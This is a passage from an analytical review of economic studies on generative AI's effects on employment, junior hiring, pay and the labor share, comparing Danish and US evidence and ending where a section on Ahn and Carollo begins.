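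*Prompting Change* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), an earlier version of the study presented at a conference, gives some reassurance. It used payroll data that began in 2018, well before the boom, and found a shortfall of about 8% after two years. Weighting the non-adopters to resemble the adopters in size, pay and hours increased the shortfall to about 14%. The direction of the result is therefore more consistent than its size.

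Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. A firm may adopt AI as part of a wider plan to grow without hiring, in which case some of the slower hiring might have happened with other technology instead. About half of the adopters reported that AI had not yet been profitable.

The effect is too small to show in national employment, because the small adopters that fell behind employ few people. Industries with more exposed jobs lost employment relative to others, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that loss to adoption. Most of it occurred because those industries had more firms that were shrinking whether or not they used AI. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) reports that Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the bank, suggested that workers who might have joined the adopting firms had found jobs elsewhere.

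### Why the two studies differ

| | Humlum and Vestergaard | Bonin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data end | December 2024 | Late 2025 |
| Adopters | Workplaces where workers report that the employer encourages chatbots | Firms that first reported using AI in 2023 |
| Comparison group | Workplaces without encouragement | Firms in the same industry that report no AI use |
| Employment | No effect; more than 2% ruled out | 6% below trend after two years, 11% by late 2025 |
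| Pay | No effect | No effect |

The Nationalbank study's later end date explains only part of the difference. The shortfall in that study had already reached 6% after two years, about when Humlum and Vestergaard's data end, but they rule out anything above 2%.

The definition of adoption probably matters more. Humlum and Vestergaard did not record when each workplace began to encourage chatbots. Some may have started only in 2024, too recently for a slowdown in hiring to have reduced their headcount, whereas every adopter in the Nationalbank study had been using AI since 2023. The comparison groups also differ. Many workers at Humlum and Vestergaard's comparison workplaces used chatbots on their own initiative, which would pull the estimates toward zero.

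Firm size may explain some of the remaining difference. Bonin and colleagues found no shortfall at large adopters, which agrees with Humlum and Vestergaard's result. If large workplaces carry more weight in Humlum and Vestergaard's sample because more of their staff responded, the average could hide a decline at small firms. However, the earlier version of the Nationalbank study found a similar pattern when it gave large firms more weight. The samples also cover different employers. More than a quarter of Humlum and Vestergaard's respondents work in the public sector, where a school's headcount, for example, depends more on its budget and pupil numbers than on chatbots.

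A direct test would apply one definition of adoption to both samples and report small firms separately. The Nationalbank study's design will be harder to repeat for later adopters, because there are fewer firms to compare them with. AI use among the firms surveyed rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and Nationalbanken's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026) reports 59%.

### What a confidence interval rules out

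A null result is an estimate that researchers cannot distinguish from zero. Its confidence interval shows which effects remain compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. An estimate of zero with an interval from −2% to +2% is strong evidence against a large effect, but an interval from −10% to +10% would be compatible with almost any plausible effect.

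In the Nationalbank study, Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with the same firms' annual accounts, the kind of data that most adoption studies use. The confidence interval ran from about −8% to +5%. A researcher with only the accounts would have reported no significant effect, although the interval includes the 6% shortfall that the firms' monthly payroll records show after two years.

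Humlum and Vestergaard's 2% limit is much tighter, but the expected effects of chatbots are also small. Employer encouragement alone raised the share of workers who had used a chatbot by about 35 percentage points. If each additional user saved 3% of their working hours, as the average user did, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use saved about 1% more of their total hours than other workplaces. If they turned all of that time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 1%, which is too small for the 2% limit to rule out.

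The limit on young workers' share of employment is more informative. If older workers all kept their jobs and the share of young workers fell by a third of a percentage point, the most the data allow, the workplace would have lost about 0.36% of its jobs, equivalent to roughly a third of the hours saved. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, estimate this ratio at 34% to 36%. So the Danish data rule out that employers turned all the saved time into fewer jobs for young workers, provided the additional users saved as much time as the average user.

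The 2% limit rules out more for pay. If users saved 3% of their hours, produced that much more and received all of the gain as higher pay, their earnings would have risen by about 3%, which the average result rules out. It does not rule out a raise of 1% or 1.5%, which would give workers a substantial share of the gain.

### How much displacement the American null results leave open

Most American studies of occupations exposed to AI have also found no clear decline in employment relative to other occupations. Meng and Chen asked how large a decline those studies could have missed. Their benchmark is the decline that would occur if firms cut an hour of employment for every hour that workers save with AI.

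Surveys suggest that between late 2024 and mid-2026, US workers spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI and saved 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. For the period of the first employment comparison that Meng and Chen re-estimated, that is about 36 hours saved for every 100 hours worked with AI. If employers cut staff by the full amount of time saved, employment would fall by about 3.6% in an occupation that uses AI for 10% of its working time.

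That first comparison comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. Meng and Chen re-estimated it with the Current Population Survey, the monthly US household survey, and their interval excludes only declines larger than about 3.9% in the same occupation. Removing the trend from 2015 to 2019 lowered that limit only to about 3.8%. Their version of a second comparison, by the economist Bharat Chandar, excludes only declines larger than about 4.5%, while the decline would be 3.5% if firms converted all the saved time into lower employment. Neither comparison can rule out that firms did so.

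Meng and Chen also ran a weaker test, comparing employment growth in 686 occupations from May 2022 to May 2025. The estimate was close to zero, but its interval included declines one and a half times as large as full conversion would cause. They calculate that the standard error would have to fall by 51% to 64% before such an estimate could exclude the full-conversion benchmark.

To derive these limits, Meng and Chen assume that employment responds equally to an hour of AI use in every occupation, and that time spent using AI is proportional to an exposure measure based partly on conversations with Anthropic's Claude. If workers in highly exposed occupations spend more time on AI than this implies, the same employment data would exclude more. The gap between 3.9% and 3.6% is so small that a modest change could reverse the first result. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing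 the results. Their calculation shows that these null results are poor evidence against displacement, not that displacement happened.

### From pay to the labor share

Even if Humlum and Vestergaard are right that adoption leaves the wage bill unchanged, the labor share would still fall if value added rose. A 4% gain, like the one in the BIS study of European firms, would lower a labor share of 60% to 57.7%.

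The table adds uncertainty in the wage bill, assuming that the 2% limit on earnings and employment also applies to total pay. The row for a 1% rise in value added shows what would happen if a workplace that encouraged AI use turned the extra hours it saved into output it could sell.

| Change in value added | Wage bill falls 2% | Wage bill unchanged | Wage bill rises 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 60.0% | 61.2% |
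| +1% | 58.2% | 59.4% | 60.6% |
| +4% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 58.8% |

With a 4% gain, the labor share falls everywhere within the Danish limits on pay. With a 1% gain, it could move either way.

Humlum and Vestergaard cannot tell which row applies because their data on firms' finances end in 2022. They found that firms with higher value added per worker in 2021 were more likely to later encourage chatbot use. But they have no data on value added for the years after adoption, so they studied only pay, hours and employment.

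Bonin and colleagues have firms' accounts for slightly longer, through 2024 in the earlier version of their study, but their findings concern employment, hiring and wages. If average pay stayed the same and employment was 11% below its path, the wage bill was also about 11% below its path. The effect on the labor share then depends on value added. A firm's labor share would fall from 60% to 53.4% if value added stayed on its path, fall to 56.2% if value added was 5% below, and stay at 60% if value added was also 11% below.

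The last case is quite possible, because a firm that wins fewer customers hires fewer people, whether or not it uses AI. The payroll register cannot distinguish that firm from one that produces as much as planned with fewer staff. Annual accounts could, but they may be too imprecise, since they could not even detect the change in employment.

### Whether collective bargaining explains the flat pay

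Collective agreements cover about 81% of Danish workers, so firms might be unable to pass on gains from AI quickly. This is a serious objection for teachers, because about 96% of those with an agreement have one that largely fixes pay for a whole sector. A teacher who saves an hour a day with a chatbot will therefore not earn more than a colleague who doesn't.

The objection that pay is too rigid to respond to AI is weaker for most of the other occupations that Humlum and Vestergaard studied. Denmark moved much of its pay bargaining from sectors to firms in the 1980s and 1990s. Across the 11 occupations, about 59% of workers covered by a collective agreement negotiate pay entirely within the firm, and another 22% have an agreement that sets only minimum pay. Nearly all covered software developers negotiate within the firm. Most workers in the study renegotiate every year, and individual pay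 changes vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points after the study's adjustments.

If bargaining rules were holding back raises, developers should have gained more than teachers, especially as developers reported larger time savings. Humlum and Vestergaard found no systematic difference between the two groups. This is only moderate evidence against that explanation, because the estimates for single occupations are imprecise and two years cover only about two rounds of negotiation.

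Competition between employers could also explain why pay looks flat. A programmer at a firm that uses AI can move to one that doesn't, so both firms have to pay roughly the going rate. Comparing them would therefore miss a fall in programmers' pay across the whole market. Bonin and colleagues acknowledged in *Prompting Change* that their wage result is partly due to this design.

Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such market-wide effects were small. In their model, adopters can change pay at other firms only if their own pay or employment changes, and they found that neither did. The 11 occupations also kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. The Nationalbank study weakens the argument from their model, because it found that small adopters hired less.

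Where bargaining rules explain the flat pay, they also affect the labor share. If an agreement fixes wages for two years and AI raises value added during that time, the labor share falls until unions and employers negotiate again. Minimum rates could also push firms to adjust hiring instead of pay, which is the pattern in the Nationalbank study. In a country with weaker bargaining, the same technology might lower pay more and hiring less.

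## Headcount and junior hiring outside Denmark

Small Danish firms hired fewer people, especially young graduates, after they adopted AI. The evidence from American firms is mixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell by about 9% at firms that adopted generative AI, while Kharazian and colleagues found that it rose by 12% at the firms that spent the most on AI per employee. Juniors earn less than their colleagues, so a change in junior hiring changes headcount, average pay and the wage bill by different amounts.

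### Firms that advertised for AI integrators

In the May 2026 version of their study, Hosseini and Lichtinger used LinkedIn résumés collected by Revelio Labs to follow about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms from 2015 to early 2025. Revelio uses the job title and the person's work history and age to sort each job into one of seven seniority levels, and the lowest two count as junior.

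Junior employment at adopters, the firms that advertised for someone to build generative AI into their work, moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms until the end of 2022. It then dropped, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower than if it had kept pace. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters than at other firms, and its trend did not change after ChatGPT's release. Junior employment also fell about 9% relative to senior employment within the same firms.

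The decline was larger in occupations where AI could do more of the work. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at adopters fell by about 7% in the most exposed quarter of occupations relative to the least exposed quarter, after accounting for the same gap at other firms. Senior employment in the most exposed occupations continued to rise.

Adopters also changed what they asked juniors to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger used a language model to match 355,000 job advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. After ChatGPT's release, tasks that AI could do became less common in adopters' advertisements for juniors, relative to other firms, though this result is only marginally significant. Advertisements for seniors did not change in this way. Juniors could have made up for the lost tasks by using AI to take over some of their seniors' work, but there was no sign of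 this in the advertisements.

US job advertisements as a whole show a similar mix of changes. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) found that the work described in 9.4 million advertisements became less exposed to AI from late 2023. About 52% of the drop in exposure came from firms advertising fewer exposed jobs, and 39% from changes in the tasks within similar jobs. Exposure fell for both reasons in junior jobs and mainly for the first in senior jobs. Wang and colleagues did not identify which firms used AI, so their results cannot show whether adopters led the change.

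### Fewer hires, not more departures

Almost all of the fall in junior employment came from reduced hiring. After 2022, the average adopter hired 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter relative to other firms. Departures also fell, by 1.1 juniors a quarter, and promotions barely changed.

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in junior hiring at adopters as about 80%, which is probably far too high. They divide the drop of 4.0 junior hires a quarter by an average of 5.06, which seems to be the average for all firms in the sample. Adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people a quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so the drop is closer to 25% of their junior hiring.

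Counting hires instead of measuring percentage changes can also exaggerate the effect at large firms. If every firm cut junior hiring by 20% because the economy slowed, an adopter might go from 15 junior hires to 12, and a non-adopter from 4 to about 3. The adopter would seem to have lost 2 more hires to AI, even though AI had no effect. The 9% fall in junior employment doesn't have this problem because it is based on percentage changes.

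The timing is harder to explain, because junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, before most of them had advertised for an AI integrator. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to take over junior work and slowed hiring early to avoid layoffs later. Mentions of AI on earnings calls tripled by the second quarter of 2023, which fits this explanation, but Hosseini and Lichtinger could not test it directly. If it is right and AI falls short of what firms expected, some of the junior jobs could return.

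They also measured the change from the date of each firm's first advertisement for an integrator. Junior employment was flat relative to other firms in the two years before that date, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8% lower after eight quarters. This links the decline to adoption more closely than the 2023 comparison does. But a firm that hires an integrator may be reorganizing in other ways, which could explain some of the decline.

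### Firms that spent the most on AI

Kharazian and colleagues studied 21,559 firms that use Ramp, which sells services such as company cards and bill payment. Two of the three authors work for Ramp and the third works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the employment records. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, but the study reports weaker results as well as strong ones.

One study compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that adopted it later. Over the first two years, headcount at the heaviest third of spenders was on average 10.2% higher than at the later adopters, with entry-level headcount 12.0% higher and other staff 7.7% higher. Among the remaining two thirds, neither total nor entry-level headcount changed significantly, and the confidence interval for entry-level staff runs from about −5% to +2%.

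The heavy spenders were small firms with 27 employees on average, 10 of them entry-level, so the gains amount to about three extra people, one of them entry-level. Light spenders had 193 employees on average. Small firms reach the top third easily because the $100 monthly minimum is already $20 per employee at a firm of five, well above light spenders' average spending per employee.

The gap in headcount grew from 2% after three months to 21% after a year and 57% after two. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that it grew because firms gradually learned to use AI well. But a startup that raises money might buy AI tools and then hire steadily for two years, which could produce the same pattern without any effect of AI. The comparison with later adopters cannot rule this out.

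Information, which includes software and internet companies, was the only industry group with a significant gain, with headcount at heavy spenders rising 13.4%. The study counts payments for renting AI models and the computers to run them, so a startup that sells an AI product would qualify as a heavy spender. Its AI spending and its staff would both grow as it gained customers. That would reflect growth in the AI industry rather than the effect of giving AI tools to staff at an ordinary firm.

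### Why the two studies disagree about juniors

Both studies use Revelio's employment records and count the same two seniority levels as junior or entry-level, so differences in the employment data can't explain the disagreement.

| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Kharazian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of adopters | 546 employees | 27 (heavy spenders), 193 (light spenders) |
| Evidence of adoption | Advertisement for an AI integrator | Payments to AI vendors |
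| Comparison group | Firms that never advertised for one | Firms that started paying later |
| Data end | March 2025 | February 2026 |
| Junior employment | −9% after six quarters | +12% (heavy), no significant change (light) |
| Senior employment | Trend unchanged | +8% (heavy), no significant change (light) |

Firm type probably matters most. A company with 546 employees may have a support team or a yearly intake of analysts whose routine work AI can do, and it can save money by hiring fewer people for those jobs. A startup with 27 employees has little of this work to cut, and its main problem is often how to grow. Hosseini and Lichtinger also left out many small startups by excluding firms with fewer than 20 new hires between 2021 and early 2025.

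Light spenders are closer to the adopters in Hosseini and Lichtinger in both size and results. The entry-level share of light spenders' staff fell by a small but significant 0.5 percentage points. But the confidence interval for their entry-level headcount excludes a 9% fall, so size cannot explain the whole difference.

The two measures of adoption may also capture different uses of AI. A firm that advertises for an integrator plans to change how it works, which may mean it needs fewer juniors. A payment to an AI vendor shows that a firm uses AI but not what for.

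Kharazian and colleagues also compared heavy spenders with firms that never adopted AI, and entry-level headcount was still about 12% higher at the heavy spenders. The choice of comparison group therefore does not fully explain the increase, but it could matter more for light spenders. If later adopters had already slowed junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest, a comparison with them would hide the same slowdown at early adopters.

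Even if both studies are right about the firms they cover, Hosseini and Lichtinger's findings matter much more for total employment and the national wage bill. The adopters in their study had roughly 5.7 million employees, while the heavy spenders together had about 44,000 when they adopted AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records from ADP are more reliable employment data than online profiles, but researchers cannot see which of ADP's clients use AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could do.

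Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. This left young workers' employment in the exposed occupations about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The same gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, with no sign of widespread job loss. As in the study of integrator advertisements, the gap came from hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the others.

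The link between AI and employment also depended on how people used it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those where they mostly collaborate with it. One standard deviation more delegation was associated with about 10% lower employment of 22- to 25-year-olds. Collaboration had no such association for young workers, and was associated with about 2% higher employment of workers aged 41 to 49.

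These results are compatible with the growth that Kharazian and colleagues found at heavy spenders. The fixed set of firms excludes any that started after January 2021, and ADP's data includes few firms with under 10 employees. If young programmers found work at new startups instead of large companies, their employment would fall in the ADP data even though some had only changed employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample, but small new firms are rare in the data either way.

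The evidence is weaker that individual firms shifted away from young workers in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm and found estimates in the same direction as their main results, but the precision varied between samples. These estimates also changed more than the main results did when the researchers improved how they classified jobs. Some of the 19% gap could therefore come from firms with many exposed young workers growing more slowly than others, for reasons that may or may not involve AI.

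National surveys show a smaller gap. In the ADP data, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the relative decline was 2%, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The two sources agree for professional, information and financial services, with relative declines of 23% and 21%. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than less exposed ones. The Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which may explain some of the difference. The 19% estimate may be accurate for office work at established firms, but it probably overstates the gap for the whole economy.

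### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

Critics have offered explanations for the gap other than AI. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed over-hiring at technology companies or remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested most of these explanations and describe their results as early indicators rather than proof that AI caused the gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated nearly the same gap between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations after controlling for sensitivity to interest rates (17.8%, compared with 17.9% before). They needed this control because, if exposed occupations depended more on cheap borrowing, young workers in them would have lost jobs when rates rose in 2022, with or without AI. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI.

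They acknowledge a weakness in this control. Their measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss the effect of higher rates on software companies that relied on investors' money. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall, which is more persuasive than the control.

Over-hiring during the pandemic is a stronger explanation, because exposed occupations did boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that decline reversed the boom by November 2022, and the other 17 came afterward. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a simple correction would have stopped when employment returned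 to its old level.

A firm that hired too many people in 2021 may need few new workers for years, because it still employs some of those people and fewer workers now leave their jobs. This would hurt young workers most. But the gap is nearly the same when computer occupations are excluded and only slightly smaller when technology firms are, so over-hiring would have to extend well beyond the technology industry to explain it.

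Hosseini and Lichtinger separately argue that adopting firms had not hired too many juniors during the boom. If they had, their junior employment should have risen faster than other firms' before 2023, and it did not.

The gap may also have started too early or too late for AI to explain it. Hiring in exposed occupations was already falling before ChatGPT came out, which AI is unlikely to explain. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy research institute, notes that once Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for other shocks, the decline among entry-level workers was not notable until 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline starting in 2024 than in late 2022, because few firms could have reorganized work around chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release. But a 2024 start fits less well with the fall in early 2023 that Hosseini and Lichtinger found at adopters.

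The general slowdown in hiring could also affect exposed jobs more. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has argued that young workers are struggling because firms now rarely hire or fire, according to Fortune. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later, just as hiring has slowed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that the slowdown doesn't fully explain the gap.

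Controlling for education shrinks the gap most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates cuts it from 18% to 9%, and in a second sample from 19% to 6%, which is no longer statistically significant. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their studies during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the control removes part of AI's effect. The data cannot separate the two explanations, so the range from 9% to 18% describes the gap in the first sample more fairly than either figure alone.

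Researchers still dispute whether remote work, which may make newcomers harder to train, explains the decline in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler's analysis pointed to remote work rather than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis as closely as they could with the ADP data and still found a link between AI exposure and a falling share of young people among new hires. The two teams used different data, and Lambert and Schindler defined juniors by job level while Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined them by age.

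### What employers report

Few employers report that AI has affected their headcount. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Firm Data on AI*. About 69% of firms used AI, but more than 90% of executives reported that it had not affected their firm's employment in the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. The Census Bureau similarly found that only 2% of US firms that used AI had cut their headcount because of it.

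Both results are compatible with a 19% gap for young workers. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the staff in the ADP data, and a little over half of them worked in exposed jobs. Even if 10% of a firm's employees were in this age group, a 19% shortfall in the exposed jobs would be about 1% of its staff. An executive could easily miss a change of that size or attribute it to a slow economy. Jobs that a firm never fills are also harder to notice than layoffs.

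The executives expected more change in the next three years. On average they predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7%, raise output by 0.8% and raise productivity by 1.4%. If value added grew as much as output and average pay stayed the same, a labor share of 60% would fall to 59.1%. But the US employees Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The forecasts leave out firms that don't exist yet, and those firms may account for a large part of future hiring.

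Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed a 2025 European Central Bank survey of about 5,000 euro area firms. Firms that used AI intensively were about 4% more likely to be adding staff than similar firms that did not use it, and firms that invested in AI were nearly 2% more likely. Small firms accounted for the difference, and large firms showed no effect. The additional hiring came from firms that used AI for research and innovation, while those that used it to reduce labor costs hired less and laid off more. Only 15% of the firms that used AI gave lower labor costs as a reason for using it.

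The European survey is weaker evidence than the American studies because it compares different firms at one point in time. Lebastard and Sondermann controlled for changes in sales, profits and investment, but a growing firm may have more money and more reasons to try AI. The survey also records whether a firm added staff, but not how many or whether they were juniors. The hiring at small European firms contrasts with the slowdown at small Danish adopters, possibly because the Danish researchers measured hiring against each firm's earlier growth. A firm that used to add five people a year and now adds two would count as growing in the European survey but as slowing in the Danish study.

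### What fewer juniors does to the wage bill

A fall in junior hiring reduces the wage bill by a smaller percentage than it reduces headcount. A firm with 40 juniors who earn $50,000 each and 40 seniors who earn $100,000 each has a wage bill of $6 million. If its value added is $10 million, its labor share is 60%. If four juniors then leave and are not replaced, junior headcount falls 10%, close to the 9% in Hosseini and Lichtinger.

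| What the firm does | Juniors | Seniors | Wage bill | Average pay | Value added that keeps the labor share at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 40 | $6.00 million | $75,000 | $10.00 million |
| Does not replace four juniors | 36 | 40 | $5.80 million | $76,316 | $9.67 million |
| Also hires two seniors | 36 | 42 | $6.00 million | $76,923 | $10.00 million |
| Grows like a heavy spender in the Ramp study | 45 | 43 | $6.55 million | $74,432 | $10.92 million |

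Headcount falls by 5%, but the wage bill falls by only 3.3% because juniors are paid less. If AI and the remaining staff do all the work the four juniors did, value added stays at $10 million and the labor share drops to 58%. If the work doesn't get done and value added falls by 3.3%, the share stays at 60%. The employment records in these studies look the same in both cases.

Hiring two seniors, perhaps to check the AI's output, brings the wage bill back to $6 million. If value added is also the same as at the start, the labor share is unchanged, even though the firm has four fewer junior jobs.

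The last row applies the growth that Kharazian and colleagues found at heavy spenders. The wage bill rises by 9.2%, but the labor share still falls if value added grows faster, as it often does in successful startups.

Average pay in the example also changes, although nobody receives a raise. It rises by 1.8% when the firm loses four juniors and falls by 0.8% when it grows like a heavy spender. A study that compares average pay before and after adoption could mistake the rise for workers sharing in the gains from AI, and the fall for a pay cut.

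## Pay in exposed firms and occupations

Studies disagree on whether AI raises or lowers pay. One US study found that starting pay fell about 11% in highly exposed occupations compared with the least exposed. Another found that weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by $89. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as pay and which workers it compares.

### Four measures of pay

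Researchers can measure pay as the amount advertised in job postings, the starting pay of new hires, the pay of people who stay in their jobs, or a firm's average pay. Only average pay enters the labor share directly, and it can move differently from the other three.

Suppose a firm employs 10 juniors at $50,000 and 10 seniors at $100,000. Four juniors leave each year, and the firm normally replaces them at the same pay. One year it adopts an AI tool, advertises a single junior job at $45,000 and hires someone for $46,000. No existing employee gets a raise.

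| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised pay, juniors | $50,000 | $45,000 | −10% |
| Starting pay, juniors | $50,000 | $46,000 | −8% |
| Pay of a junior who stays | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0% |
| Average pay | $75,000 | $79,176 | +5.6% |
| Wage bill | $1,500,000 | $1,346,000 | −10.3% |

Average pay can rise just because a firm has fewer juniors, as it did at the firm that did not replace four of them. Researchers can remove this effect by holding the mix of workers constant. At that firm, average pay would have fallen by 0.4% if juniors had remained half the staff. Researchers can also follow the same people over time, but that leaves out new hires, whose pay usually reacts first.

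### Advertised and starting pay

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, measured median hourly, advertised and starting pay in US industries such as information, finance and professional services. Median pay comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, which runs to 2025, and advertised and starting pay come from Revelio's records to June 2026.

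The analysis of the Revelio data compared more and less exposed occupations within the same firm and year, and allowed for pay changing differently in occupations suited to remote work.

The table shows how much inflation-adjusted pay changed relative to 2022 for an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure, compared with one at the 10th percentile.

| Pay measure | Relative change |
|---|---|
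| Advertised pay, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting pay, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Starting pay in junior jobs, 2026 | −7.5% |
| Starting pay in mid-level jobs, 2026 | −3.2% |
| Starting pay in senior jobs, 2026 | −1.8% (not significant) |
| Median pay, 2025 | −4.9% |

Median pay fell less than starting pay because most people in the survey already had their jobs. Starting pay at high and low exposure moved in parallel from 2018 to 2022, then differed by about 4% in 2023 and 2024 and 8% in 2025. Junior pay fell in every age group, including people over 40, not just among recent graduates.

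Starting pay fell more overall than at any of the three job levels, so lower pay within levels may not explain the whole decline. Differences between the samples for the three levels may account for some of the gap, but new jobs in exposed occupations may also have shifted toward lower levels. That would reduce average starting pay even if each level paid the same as before. Controlling for new workers' education, experience, sex and race barely changed the result, but these controls did not include job level.

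The size of the fall also depends on the method. Starting pay has fallen by an average of 5.8% since ChatGPT's release, but by only about 2.5% when Azar and colleagues gave equal weight to every combination of firm, occupation and metropolitan area. Revelio also uses a model to estimate many starting wages from details such as job title, employer and location. Advertised pay, which is not estimated this way, fell too, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its exact size.

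In the survey of employers, Azar and colleagues estimated that employment fell by about 11% over the same range of exposure, but the change was not statistically detectable. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from a 28% fall to a 10% rise, so the result is weak evidence that firms lowered pay instead of cutting jobs.

In exposed jobs, people who listed generative AI skills on their profiles had starting pay 8% to 9% higher than others in the same kind of job at the same firm. They may have earned more for other reasons, such as being more ambitious or better qualified.

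### Fewer job moves and more power for employers

An employer can pay workers less than their output is worth only if they will not easily leave. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of occupational exposure was associated with a fall of 3.0 percentage points in the share of workers who left their employer each year, nearly a fifth of the earlier rate. Almost all of the fall was in moves straight to another job, which dropped by more than a quarter. Moves into lasting non-employment did not change significantly.

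Azar and colleagues then tested whether departures had become less sensitive to pay. They measured this with the separation elasticity, which averaged −2.3, meaning that a firm that paid 1% more had about 2.3% fewer departures. Because a firm might raise its offers when many people are leaving, they predicted each job's advertised pay from how well the same firm paid in other occupations.

After ChatGPT's release, the elasticity of job departures with respect to pay moved from −5.2 to −2.9 in the most exposed fifth of jobs and from −1.9 to −1.4 in the least exposed fifth. Workers at all levels of exposure became less likely to leave over pay, and the change was largest in the most exposed jobs.

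A standard model turns these elasticities into the gap between what a worker adds to the firm's revenue and what the firm pays:

Gap as a share of pay = 1 / (2 × size of the separation elasticity)

In the most exposed fifth, the gap between the revenue a worker adds and the worker's pay grew from 9.7% to 17.0% of pay. A worker who added $100 to revenue would have received $91 before and $85 afterward. In the least exposed fifth, the gap grew from 26.7% to 36.9%, so a worker who added $100 would have received $79 before and $73 afterward.

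The gap grew by 75% in the most exposed fifth and by 38% in the least exposed, but the model implies similar pay cuts for the two groups, about 6% and 7% respectively. The model therefore cannot explain why pay in the most exposed jobs fell behind pay in the least exposed ones. These estimates fit better with a general loss of bargaining power at a time when most firms were hiring less.

Azar and colleagues present the gaps as an illustration rather than a measurement. They also note that employers could have gained this power without AI changing how they set pay. If firms need fewer people for exposed tasks, workers get fewer rival offers and have less reason to leave. Either way, the labor share could fall even if AI took over no tasks, because firms would pay workers a smaller share of what they produce.

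### Pay by seniority in exposed firms

*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, compared whole US firms instead of occupations. It used Revelio's records of 138 million workers and scored each firm's exposure by the jobs it had in October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. It compared the four most exposed fifths of firms with the least exposed fifth.

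Starting pay at the more exposed firms fell 4.5% relative to the least exposed. It fell 6.3% in junior jobs and 5.9% in mid-level jobs, while pay in senior jobs was stable or rose. In the most exposed fifth of firms, starting pay fell 7.7% overall. The two versions share authors and much of their data, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Exposed firms also filled fewer of their new jobs with juniors and more with mid-level staff, and for a time promoted juniors faster. This can lower average starting pay at both levels without anyone earning less. Suppose a firm fills three junior jobs at $48,000, $50,000 and $58,000, and two mid-level jobs at $80,000 each. The next year it hires five similar people at the same pay, except that the strongest junior candidate gets a mid-level title and $62,000. Average junior pay falls from $52,000 to $49,000, and average mid-level pay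 falls from $80,000 to $74,000.

New titles would not explain the 4.5% fall across all levels, since average pay for the five jobs in the example goes up. Exposed firms also hired a smaller share of college graduates into junior and mid-level jobs, but this probably explains little of the fall. Although less educated recruits usually earn less, controlling for college education made almost no difference in the 2026 version.

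### People who stay and people who switch

Ahn and Carollo (2026), both at the Federal Reserve Board, used the Current Population Survey in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* to measure how much each person's hourly pay changed over 12 months. Because the study follows the same people, changes in who gets hired affect its results less.

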